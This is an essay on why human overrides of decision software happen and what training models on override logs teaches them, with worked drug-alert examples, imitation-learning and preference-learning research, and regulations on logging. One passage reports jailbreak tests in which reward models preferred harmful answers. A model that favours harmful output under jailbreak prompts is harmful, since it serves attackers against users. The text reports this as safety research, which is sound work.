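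### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. The agency's real headquarters was about 300 meters away.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. Officers had a street address for the procurement agency but no exact location. They estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, a method that Tenet called unsuitable for aiming bombs. The databases that should have exposed the error still placed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Reviewers then checked the target against records that contained the same mistakes, so their approval was almost no evidence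 that the target was correct.

As at Minab, other people in the same government had the correct information. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering told Chinese officials in June 1999 that American officials had visited the new embassy several times, but that nobody had entered its location in the targeting databases. The officials who had visited knew where the embassy was but had no reason to think that the planners needed that information.

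The American accounts also describe an intelligence officer who doubted the target before the strike. He had seen information that placed the procurement headquarters elsewhere, though he did not know that the building was an embassy. He contacted staff working on the air campaign, but the mission went ahead.

The officer had outside information but lacked the authority to override the target selection. He also suspected only that the building might be the wrong one, not that it was the Chinese embassy. That is a less alarming warning, and someone who expects to lose a military target by waiting may not act on it. But his doubt was still a good reason for delay, because the planners had no reason to bomb this address if the procurement agency was somewhere else.

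In both Kunduz and Belgrade, the better course was to find out, before firing, why the human and the system disagreed. The Kunduz crew needed a more specific description, and the Belgrade planners needed evidence about the building from outside the database. Considered alone, Kunduz would suggest that people should trust the system's coordinates over their own impressions, while Belgrade would suggest that they should trust an officer's doubts over the database.

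### Which cases become public

Investigators examined the Kunduz and Belgrade strikes because people died. When a reviewer recognizes a school and takes it off a target list, there is no strike, and usually no inquiry or news report. Military secrecy hides most of the remaining cases. Stanislav Petrov's correct override is famous partly because such overrides so rarely become known, and his became public only years later.

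This makes the public cases a poor guide to how often people are right. Suppose reviewers raise doubts about 40 targets and are right about 30 of them. Commanders drop 28 of those 30 and strike the other two, which turn out to be civilian buildings. The public hears about the two strikes and may conclude that commanders always ignore good warnings, even though they heeded 28 of the 30. The public also never hears about the ten mistaken doubts, so it can't judge whether reviewers should have more power to stop a strike.

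Even a well-known failure can leave little usable evidence. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment at Minab, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with those involved, and that these interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A US official, however, said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would be withheld until at least 3 November.

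Investigations of single failures can still show where a fact was and what kept it from the people who needed it, but not whether Maven has made errors more or less common. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides.

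The military could make such checks more easily than a bail court can, because a building is a school or a barracks whether or not anyone strikes it. Analysts could draw a random sample of database entries, including targets that commanders struck, dropped or never considered, and compare each with new imagery and other sources. They would learn how many entries were wrong and how often the dropped targets were civilian. The sample would be less informative about a commander who knew a building was military but spared it because families lived next door, since he wasn't correcting a database error.

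## What a model learns when it is trained on overrides

Developers can study overrides one at a time or use a whole log of them to train the next version of the system. Such a log usually records what people did but not what they knew.

Suppose 100 patients have charts that look identical to a hospital's software, each listing the same two interacting drugs. Thirty of the patients have stopped taking the older drug, so the right decision is to dismiss the alert for them and follow it for the other 70. The doctors ask every patient whether they still take the older drug and make the right decision in all 100 cases.

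A model that copies the doctors' frequencies will drop the alert for 30 percent of these charts, chosen at random. It will be right for 9 of the 30 patients who stopped the drug (0.3 × 30) and 49 of the 70 who didn't (0.7 × 70), or 58 percent of all the charts. A model that always keeps the alert is right 70 percent of the time. In general, if the hidden fact applies to a share p of the cases, copying is right in a share p² + (1 − p)² of all cases, which is never more than the larger of p and 1 − p.

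The gap widens if wrongly dropping an alert does ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping one. Always keeping the alert then causes 30 units of harm. Copying causes 231, because it drops the alert for 21 patients who are still in danger and keeps it for 21 who aren't.

### When the average is good enough

As with Recht's predictions, a model without the hidden fact can do no better than give the whole group one answer. The best such answer is the majority choice for a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the average for a dose or a price under squared error. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska therefore aim for the expert's average action given everything recorded so far, in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025). Earlier events can narrow the set of cases being averaged, because they may hint at what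 the expert knew.

A model can also learn an average that suits none of the situations it came from. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) describes a model that learns to drive from data that leave out the speed limit. It tends toward the human drivers' average speed, which is too fast for a winding road and too slow for a highway. In heavy traffic, though, the drivers' speed doesn't depend on the limit, so copying them works. A hospital could look for similar conditions, such as a ward where nurses give and record every dose, so that few patients can have stopped a drug without the software having a record of it.

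The average is also wrong when the hidden fact becomes more or less common. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies this problem for learners that have only noisy measurements of what the expert knew. If pharmacists begin confirming medication lists, the share of patients who have stopped the older drug might fall from 30 percent to 5 percent. A model that still drops 30 percent of alerts would then be right 68 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one that always keeps them. But in a clinic where 60 percent of patients had stopped the drug, always keeping the alert would be right only 40 percent of the time.

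These errors matter more when a person can no longer correct them. A doctor who sees an unnecessary alert can ask her patient and dismiss it. If the model has dropped the alert, nothing prompts her to ask, so the 21 patients whose alerts it wrongly dropped are in more danger than the 30 who would have received an unnecessary one.

### The driver who hears a horn

More data doesn't necessarily help. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers but has no microphone. In their simplified version, there is a one-half chance of a car in each of three positions, ahead, behind and to the side. A horn sounds when the number of cars is odd. The human driver acts on the horn and is always right.

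A learner with cameras on every side can count the cars, work out when the horn sounded and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, it is right half the time whatever rule it applies to the other two views, because a car is at the side half the time and changes the correct action. The learner needs inputs that contain what the driver learned from the horn, but it doesn't need a microphone. Pharmacy refill records might similarly stand in for a patient's remark that he stopped taking a drug.

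Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact condition for a single decision. Let A be the human's action, Y the outcome and Z some set of the learner's inputs. The learner can match the human's performance if there is a Z for which

Y ⊥ A | Z, after removing the effect of A itself on Y.

Once Z is known, the human's choice must carry no further information about how things would turn out. The learner can then copy how often the human chose each action for each value of Z. If no such Z exists, knowing which variables affect which others isn't enough to guarantee a match, although particular patterns in the data sometimes make a match possible.

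This condition is close to the null hypothesis of ExpertTest, so signs in a log that people used outside information are also a reason not to train a model to imitate them. For example, a model that copied the emergency physicians' admission rates would lack whatever helped the physicians distinguish between patients with identical inputs.

Hidden influences unrelated to the outcome do not cause this harm. A model that copied the Louisiana judges would reproduce the extra severity that followed football losses, but would spread it across cases at random. The model and the judges would then perform equally well.

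For a series of decisions, Kumor and colleagues work backward from the last one, checking each on the assumption that the learner, not the human, will make all the later ones. This assumption matters because a later decision can make an early mistake harmless, but it may not if the human's later choice only worked in combination with something the human knew earlier.

### Causal confusion

A learner can have all the inputs it needs and still rely on the wrong one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking in the recordings from the light, but on the road the light stays off until the model brakes. A model trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

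Training on hospital records can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a pharmacist adds the note "interaction reviewed" to the chart whenever a doctor dismisses an alert. If developers train on charts as they stood at the end of the day, the model can learn to drop the alert when the note is present. But a new patient's chart won't have that note yet when the software makes its recommendation. Training on snapshots of the inputs, taken when the software made each recommendation, prevents this particular mistake.

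The usual test of a trained model, which measures how well it predicts data it wasn't trained on, can hide the problem. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results for two driving models, one of which also received the car's recent path. That model predicted human actions better in new recordings, but it had about twice as many collisions in actual driving (6.49 against 3.38). A hospital that chose the model that best predicted its doctors' overrides could likewise choose the worse one.

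To solve this, they train a network that can act on many different guesses about which inputs caused the expert's actions. They then choose among the guesses by asking the expert about situations where the guesses disagree, or by letting the network act and comparing the results. Both methods help a learner choose among the inputs it has, but they can't supply a missing one.

Confusion can also come from events the expert didn't know about. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise during holidays. An algorithm that doesn't receive the dates may learn that higher prices increase sales.

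Shao and colleagues simulated ticket pricing by experts who knew about factors such as seasonal demand, but not about changes in operating costs, when they set the profit margin. A model that only copied the experts earned little more than random pricing, even when it also received the history. The researchers' method came closest to the experts by using older history, from before the current cost changes, to filter those changes out. It assumes that the unknown influence is added to the expert's action and fades with time. The researchers warn that this doesn't suit every setting, healthcare in particular.

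### Learning preferences from overrides

Instead of copying actions, developers can train a reward model to score them. Singh and colleagues treat each override as a comparison in which a clinician preferred her own action, a′, to the system's recommendation, r. They extend the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores:

P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])

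- R is the value of an action for a patient in state s, given the clinic's payment contract and organisation, c.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.
- κ is the clinician's capability in the relevant area of medicine, from 0 to 1.
- β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ sets how closely choices follow value. It also sets how much each clinician's decisions count in training.

A clinician with β = 1 prefers her own action 73 percent of the time when it is better by one unit, and one with β = 3 prefers it 95 percent of the time. The ordinary version of the formula also has a β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a larger β describes people whose choices more closely track the underlying reward.

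When the 100 charts are weighted equally, the reward model scores dismissing the alert 0.85 lower than following it, because ln(30/70) = −0.85. It gives every patient these same scores, including the 30 who don't need the alert. If 60 of the patients had stopped the older drug, the model would score dismissal higher for everyone, including the 40 still in danger.

#### Suppression bias

Singh and colleagues introduced the capability weight to prevent a different error, suppression bias, which is the loss of recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out. Suppose the system correctly recommends that primary care clinicians start a heart failure drug, but 70 percent of them lack the confidence and refer the patient to a cardiologist. An unweighted reward model will score referral above the drug, and the system will stop recommending the drug.

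They give the 70 percent a capability of about 0.2. Suppose the other 30 percent, who accept the recommendation, have a capability of 0.9. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, each hesitant clinician has a weight of 0.3 and each confident one a weight of 1. Per 100 clinicians, the weights total 21 against the drug and 30 for it, so the result favors the drug. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the totals are 77 against and 43.5 for, and the bias remains. The correction therefore depends on how steeply the weight rises with capability, which developers have to choose or estimate.

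#### Capability and outside information

The weight works less well when an override rests on outside information. A nurse practitioner two years out of training can learn from a patient that he stopped taking a drug just as well as an experienced internist can. A low weight discounts her override even though the fact is just as true. A high weight on the internist's override does more harm, because it pushes the reward model further against the alert for every patient with the same chart.

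The scheme makes this problem worse by rating clinicians as more capable when the reward model predicts their decisions well. Suppose one doctor asks all 100 patients about the older drug, and another asks none and follows every alert. The reward model predicts "follow" each time, so it correctly predicts 70 of the first doctor's decisions and all 100 of the second's. The second doctor gets the higher capability score and more influence over the next round of training, although she made the wrong decision for 30 patients.

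Singh and colleagues propose some protection. Before training, a classifier would estimate which of their five types each override is, using any reason the clinician gave and the clinician's past pattern of overrides. Overrides that vary from patient to patient suggest private information or judgment, and consistent ones suggest a lack of skill, so the classifier might recognize the doctor who asks. But it would also treat an override as more likely to reflect a lack of skill if most highly rated colleagues accept the same recommendation, and those colleagues may accept it because their patients told them nothing.

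The scheme gives judgment overrides full weight in the reward model and capability overrides a reduced weight, but it doesn't specify a weight for overrides based on private information. Zero would be the safest choice until the system receives the missing fact.

#### Recommendations that disappear

Once a reward model scores a recommendation low enough, the system stops showing it. Clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the log contains no new evidence that it was right. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. They imagine an organisation whose clinicians refer too few patients to cardiology. The system learns to suggest fewer referrals, and patients who needed a referral get worse without anyone connecting this to the missing suggestion. Override rates are low, so the system appears to be working well.

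Weighting by capability can make this worse if the highest-rated clinicians share the same bad habit. Singh and colleagues recommend tracking what the system has stopped recommending, comparing it with clinical guidelines, and periodically bringing back low-scored recommendations to test them on cases set aside. For the drug alert, staff could call a sample of patients whose alerts the model had dropped and ask which drugs they were taking.

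### Hidden context in human feedback

Chatbot developers use the same kind of formula to learn from people's comparisons of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects those comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes facts only the person can see, differences in taste, conflicting instructions and inconsistency.

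"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that standard preference learning combines the unseen influences on people's choices by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. The rule ignores how much each win mattered. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

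Overrides have the same weakness. If 60 of the 100 patients have stopped the older drug, dismissal is preferred in 60 of the 100 comparisons. But if a missed interaction is ten times as bad as an unnecessary alert, dismissing every alert causes 400 units of harm and keeping every alert causes 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the option with the best average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Preference learning ranks options correctly when hidden context affects them all in the same random way. But a stopped drug affects the two options in opposite ways, making dismissal safe and the alert pointless.

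Their alternative gives each option a range of possible scores rather than a single score. A wide range suggests that the score depends on something the model can't see. They tested the method on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which standard applied to each comparison. When trained on the helpfulness data alone, one version of the method attributed 89 percent of the variation in scores to the answers themselves. The figure was 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53 percent for the two combined.

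Choosing answers by the low end of the range also made the reward model safer. When tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of the prompts. The most cautious version did so for 13 percent, but was slightly less accurate on helpfulness.

A hospital could use such ranges to find the charts on which its doctors' decisions vary most. The range wouldn't show whether the doctors disagreed about the risk or had heard different things from their patients. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) goes further by inferring each person's preferences from a few examples. That could help with judgment overrides, since a doctor who thinks an alert overstates the risk will probably think so again. It is less useful when a doctor overrides an alert because a patient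 has stopped taking a drug, since that fact applies only to that patient.

People's aims can also affect which questions they ask. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a reward model may then fail to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the aim, and that developers usually can't observe the aim.

### Teaching a language model facts it doesn't have

When a doctor corrects a language model's draft of a patient's notes, she may add something only she knows, such as "stopped the older drug in May". If developers train the model on her corrected version, they reward it for writing a detail that nothing in its input supports. The model may then learn to make up similar details for other patients.

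The closest evidence concerns a somewhat different case, in which the missing fact is general knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, gave Google's PaLM 2-S model further training on questions and answers, only some of which it could already answer correctly. The model learned the unfamiliar answers slowly, and as it learned them, it got worse at questions it could previously answer. A version trained only on unfamiliar facts correctly answered 96 percent of the questions the original model had answered most reliably when training stopped early, but only 56 percent after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unfamiliar examples avoided most of the decline.

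One explanation was that such training teaches a model to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented places in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model may misplace a real city such as Milan. With a million new facts, accuracy on known ones fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, but by at most 4 when they had random codes instead. If the models had learned to guess, the codes should have done as much damage, so the main cause seems to be interference between similar names.

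In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2 by penalizing the model when its answers drifted from those of an earlier copy of itself. That makes new facts safer to teach, but the experiment didn't measure whether models added unsupported details about new people, so it doesn't settle what happens with the doctor's notes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work closer to the original worry, in which models answered unfamiliar questions much as their training examples had answered other unfamiliar questions.

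Training is also an unreliable way to supply a missing fact. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model recalled none of the newly introduced entities with uncommon names, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' models learned all of the invented places. Even a model with perfect recall would need a patient's medication in its input each time, because the medication may change next week.

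### Robots and the people who correct them

People can also train a robot by correcting it as it works. In a widely used method called DAgger, the robot acts and an expert labels the right action for each situation it gets into. The robot can then learn to recover from its own mistakes, because the labels cover situations that recordings of a skilled person rarely contain. But the expert may still rely on facts the robot can't observe. If she stops the robot because she hears someone coming around a corner, and it has only a forward camera, it receives a picture of an empty corridor and the instruction to stop.

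Researchers face the same difficulty when they train robots in simulation, where the teacher is often a program that has complete information. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) notes that two situations can look the same to the student but require different actions. Its robot therefore also receives its past sensor readings and a plan made from the initial scene.

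Another approach is to change what the teacher knows. *Racing the Clock* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects, compares a teacher that knows where the object is with one that must search room by room. The informed teacher goes straight to the object, and the student can't see why. The searching teacher demonstrates a method the student can copy without knowing where the object is. For the same reason, a record of a doctor asking her patient about the older drug is better training data than a record of her dismissing the alert.

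### Comparing the remedies

The 100 charts show how differently the possible remedies perform.

| What developers do | Right decisions by the model, out of 100 | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the doctors' frequencies | 58 | The log alone |
| Add the missing input | 100 | A current record of which drugs each patient takes |
| Exclude the 30 information overrides | 70 | A reliable reason for each override |
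| Teach the model to ask | 100 | A correct answer from every patient |
| Train on outcomes without adjustment | 30 | The log and the patients' later health |

Developers who add the input also need its past values, because old cases without them will still teach the model the average.

Excluding the information overrides leaves 70 cases in which doctors followed the alert, so the model always keeps the alert. This works in a hospital where doctors make the final decision, since they can dismiss the other 30 alerts. But exclusion changes what the model's risk estimates mean. Suppose 14 of the 70 patients who take both drugs would come to harm. The risk is 14 percent for all 100 charts and 20 percent for the remaining 70. The higher figure is right for a doctor who has confirmed that her patient takes both drugs, but too high for a system that acts without checking this.

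Here, 100 questions prevent 30 errors, so asking is worthwhile if an error is more than about three times as bad as the inconvenience of a question. If only one patient in 100 had stopped the drug, an error would have to be more than 100 times as bad. A model could ask only about charts on which doctors' decisions vary widely. To learn when to ask, it needs training examples that include the doctors' questions and the patients' answers, which most override logs leave out.

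Outcomes can mislead a model badly, even though they seem the most objective guide. The 30 patients whose doctors dismissed the alert don't take both drugs, so the combination harms none of them. Suppose that 4 of the other 70 do poorly because the replacement drug works less well. Dismissing the alert then has the better record, so a model trained on these outcomes would drop the alert for everyone. Without it, 14 of the 70 patients who still take both drugs would be harmed.

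Singh and colleagues recognize this danger and call for statistical methods that make accepted and overridden cases comparable, such as matching patients with similar characteristics. But matching on the chart would change nothing here, because all 100 charts are already identical. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) shows that when hidden context affects both events and rewards, a log alone isn't enough to determine the value of each action. It can be enough if it also contains suitable proxies for the hidden context. A refill record might be one, since a patient who last collected the older drug eight months ago has probably stopped taking it.

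## What an override record has to contain

Developers need to know which overrides were information overrides, so they can keep them out of training, and what information was missing, so they can add it as an input. Most logs contain neither fact. A record that contains both needs eight fields. The table below shows them for the two doctors from the first example, with invented details.

| Field | Question it answers | First doctor | Second doctor |
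|---|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot, with the date someone last confirmed each item | What did the system have, and was any of it stale? | Both drugs on the list; older one confirmed 14 months ago | The same |
| Version of the model or rule | Can staff re-run the same system? | Interaction rule, version 12 | The same |
| Recommendation and confidence | What did the system advise, and how strongly? | Avoid the combination; "serious"; no probability given | The same |
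| The human's action | What did the person do instead? | Prescribed the new drug at full dose | The same |
| Fact relied on | What did the person know? | Patient stopped the older drug last week | No new fact; thinks the alert overstates the risk |
| Source of the fact and time it was known | Did the person know it when deciding? | Patient said so, before the order | Not applicable |
| Whether the system could have received it | What should the hospital fix? | Yes, if staff had confirmed the list first | It already had everything he used |
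| Later outcome | Was the fact true, and how did the patient do? | Pharmacy confirms no refills; no harm in 30 days | Patient takes both drugs; no harm in 30 days |

Software can fill in the first four fields without asking the doctor. It should also do this when the doctor follows the alert, because the statistical tests compare overrides with accepted recommendations. The doctor fills in the next two fields. Someone else should decide whether the system could have received the fact, since doctors can be wrong about that, as was the one who counted kidney disease twice.

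Singh and colleagues propose storing, for each recommendation, the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response, the action taken, the clinician's identity, the organisation's circumstances and the outcome. The list has no field for information the system lacked, but it records the action well. The response can be "accept", "modify" or "reject", and a modification also shows how far, and in which direction, the recommendation was from what the clinician wanted. A doctor who halves a dose disagrees much less than one who stops the drug, but many logs would list both as "overridden".

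### Details that decide whether the record is useful

An override record should measure the age of each input from the last time someone confirmed it. A hospital may have copied a medication list from another clinic yesterday, but the entry for the older drug could have been last confirmed 14 months ago. Showing that age in the alert would also help the second doctor, who has no reason to think his patient stopped taking the drug but could easily ask.

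With the input snapshot and the system version, staff can re-run the system with the missing fact added and see whether its answer changes. This is harder with language models, because the same inputs can produce different answers and a supplier may retire the version the hospital used. Staff need to store the original answer and, while the version is still available, run each case several times with and without the fact. If a model flags a prescription in nine runs out of ten without the fact and in one out of ten with it, the fact explains most of the disagreement.

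An override record needs the time when the person learned the fact behind the override, because the timing can change what needs fixing. Suppose the software recommends a drug at 10:00, a potassium result arrives at 10:05 and the doctor rejects the drug at 10:10. The laboratory feed works, so the hospital needs software that rechecks its advice when a new result arrives, rather than a new input.

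Whoever fills in the seventh field can choose among four answers, each with its own repair:

- The system already had the fact. Developers should check how it used it.
- Another database had it. The two need a connection, as with the analyst's note about the school in Minab.
- Nobody had recorded it, but staff could have asked. The hospital can add the question to its routine.
- It was too rare or too hard to code. The human needs to keep the authority to override.

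The outcome field needs a deadline set in advance, such as hospital admission within 90 days, or reviewers can keep looking until they find a result they like. It also needs a "not known" option. Singh and colleagues point out that patients change insurers or get care elsewhere, and that records capture deaths and hospital stays much better than a slow decline at home.

### Why the snapshot can't wait

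After the visit, the first doctor correctly removes the older drug from the list. A reviewer who opens the chart a month later finds one drug and a warning about two. The software was working from an outdated list, but it appears to have malfunctioned.

Many databases keep a history of every change, which sometimes lets staff reconstruct the chart as it was at 10:00. But a laboratory may stamp a result with the time a nurse drew the blood, and the result may reach the alert software two hours later. A reconstruction from those times would include a value the software didn't yet have. To avoid this error, staff would need the arrival time of every item, and recording those times is most of the work of building the snapshot.

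The record of past scores may also belong to another organization. At Georgia State University, the risk scores came from an outside company's software, and Schechtman and colleagues had to work without them.

For a drug alert, a snapshot is only a few lines of text. For a scan, the hospital can store a reference to the original image and a digital fingerprint, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the file.

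### Why the reason should come before the outcome

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. A doctor whose patient did well may sincerely remember a reassuring sign that she hardly noticed at the time.

Suppose a clinician overrides 50 alerts on a hunch, and 40 of the patients do well. Asked afterwards, she recalls a reassuring sign in 30 of those 40 patients and in 2 of the 10 who did badly. Patients with the sign seem to have done well 94 percent of the time (30 of 32), compared with 80 percent for all her overrides. But the sign may have no predictive value, because the outcomes influenced what she remembered. Recording the sign before she knew the outcomes would have prevented this.

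Meehl's test also requires reasons for overrides to be recorded before the outcome is known. The test counts how often an observer is right when she claims to see a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, so it needs a list of all her claims. If a hospital asks for reasons only after a patient comes to harm, its list will contain the claims that failed and none of those that worked.

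Pilots can't write anything down during a warning, which is one reason aircraft carry recorders. A doctor can usually write a sentence about an override before the patient leaves the clinic. The software should then lock the entry and attach any later correction as a separate, dated note.

### Objections to asking people for reasons

#### Time

Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician who manages 200 patients with chronic illnesses would deal with 400 to 600 recommendations a week. If she overrides half of 500 and spends 20 seconds explaining each override, the explanations take about 83 minutes a week. She will probably start typing whatever closes the text box.

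A hospital can estimate what share of its overrides are based on outside information by asking the reasons for a random 5 percent instead of all of them. In this example, that takes about four minutes a week. With a random sample of 400, the estimate will usually be within five percentage points of the true share, even if the log contains a million overrides.

But a sample doesn't help the patients outside it, whose medication lists stay wrong. So it makes sense to ask about every override where a mistake could kill someone, and to sample the rest. The hospital should calculate percentages separately for the two groups, because doctors may override high-risk alerts for different reasons than routine ones.

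A short interview on the same day can replace the box. The interviewer shows the doctor the snapshot, asks what she knew that isn't in it, and asks whether she would have followed the advice if she hadn't known it. Her answer to the second question is still a guess, but she remembers the case better than she would a month later.

People write useful notes when they have the time and a use for them. The Georgia State advisors left 1,888 optional comments on their meetings, more than one for every three meetings, while doctors in Riyadh almost never typed a reason for an override. Much of this gap may be because the advisors were describing a conversation with a student they would see again, while the doctors were in the middle of entering an order. The two settings also differ in many other ways.

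#### Invented reasons

Much of what doctors enter to get past an alert is meaningless, as the hospital logs showed. A form that requires a new fact makes this worse, because a doctor who disagrees without having one will have to make one up. The form should offer "No new fact, I disagree" and "No time today" as choices.

Staff can also check a sample of the claims. Suppose a pharmacist follows up 200 claims that a patient had stopped a drug. She confirms 150, finds 20 to be false and can't settle the other 30, so between 75 and 90 percent of the claims were true. Doctors who know that someone checks their claims also have a reason to make them carefully.

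A doctor's stated reason for an override, such as that the patient lives near the hospital, can be true without being the real reason. Only how the doctor treats other patients can show this.

Relying on doctors' stated reasons for overrides can make the record less accurate. If a hospital lets doctors override on outside information but restricts them when they merely disagree, they have a motive to claim outside information. The hospital can limit this by checking claims, but only for facts that someone else can confirm. It might do better to base any limits on a doctor's results over many cases than on the reason she gives in one.

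#### Lawsuits

A doctor may worry that a lawyer will read "I think this alert overstates the risk" aloud in court if she writes it in the record. A bland entry such as "will monitor" seems safest to her, but it is the least useful to developers.

Aviation partly solves this by promising not to punish pilots for certain events they report. Hospitals can also keep safety reports separate from the patient's chart. In the United States, a 2005 federal law protects some reports made to patient safety organisations, but it doesn't cover the medical record. A hospital shouldn't be able to hide everything, because an injured patient has a fair claim to know why a doctor ignored a warning. A specific entry can help the doctor, too. Unlike "clinically irrelevant", the entry "Patient says he stopped the older drug last week" shows that she asked.

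#### Privacy

A snapshot is a second copy of sensitive data, and typed reasons can reveal more than the official record, as the Georgia State comment about a student's health did. An organisation can reduce the risk by storing only the inputs the system used, limiting who can read the reasons, and deleting the records when they are no longer needed.

Deleting the logs early also causes a problem, because some outcomes take years to measure. The Georgia State trial measured graduation after six years, so a university that deleted its logs after six months could not have compared its advisors' decisions with that outcome.

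#### Facts nobody can put into words

The doctor who thinks a patient "looks unwell" can't fill in the fifth field properly. She can still record that her impression came from the bedside and not the chart, and she can give her own estimate of the risk, such as 40 percent when the model estimates 12. Analysts don't need to know what she noticed to test whether her estimates predict outcomes among patients with identical model inputs. If her estimates do, interviews about the cases where she and the model differed most might reveal the cue. If the interviews fail, the hospital still has evidence that she should keep her authority to override.

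### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main European and American rules on these systems do not require people to record why they overrode one.

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets the broadest duties, but the relevant ones do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of certain regulated products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the first group covers areas such as education, employment and the administration of justice, and the second includes medical devices. Products of a type already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their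 design changes significantly.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" the output. The article's text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, does not require anyone to record that someone did so, or why.

Article 12 requires the systems to be able to automatically log events relevant to finding risks and monitoring how the system works. A company could reasonably conclude that overrides belong in the log, since a sudden rise in them is a sign of trouble, but the article doesn't list them. The AAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

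The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs for these systems to include the times of use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. If an officer rejects a match, the log will therefore contain the image and the officer's identity but need not contain the reason.

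According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the organisation's control, so a university whose supplier holds the risk scores might have no logs to keep.

For medical devices and some other products, the July law also lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 14, but not Article 26, where product law already gives equal protection. The two doctors' alert probably falls outside the Act, because the Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, and the alert only applies fixed rules.

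#### US health software

In the United States, the HTI-1 rule comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a record of overrides. It covers medical records software that ONC, the federal health IT office, certifies. The software must let users give feedback on "evidence-based" advice, meaning advice based on research or guidelines, and must be able to export that feedback. The export includes the advice, the action taken, any feedback the user gave, the user, the date and the location, according to ONC's guide *Decision support interventions* (2024).

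The requirement has large gaps. It applies to the software, so doctors don't have to give a reason for an override. The export doesn't have to include the patient data the software had at the time. The requirement doesn't cover predictive models, and it seems not to cover the two doctors' alert either, because the rule treats drug-interaction checks separately from the advice that needs a feedback function.

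For predictive models, HTI-1 instead required developers to make available to users 31 facts about each tool, including its purpose, known limits and performance. They describe the model in general, not the data it received for a particular patient. The required details about inputs focus on items such as race, sex and date of birth, so an internist could have read all 31 facts without learning whether the model used potassium.

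A new rule, HTI-5, will soon end that duty, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets the main effective date at 60 days after publication. Publication on 28 October makes that 27 December 2026, and some parts take effect on 1 January. The rule's effect on the feedback function is less clear. The proposal isn't a safe guide, because it would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria, according to Reed Smith, and the final rule removes 14. Hospitals that rely on the exports should check the revised criterion before the rule takes effect.

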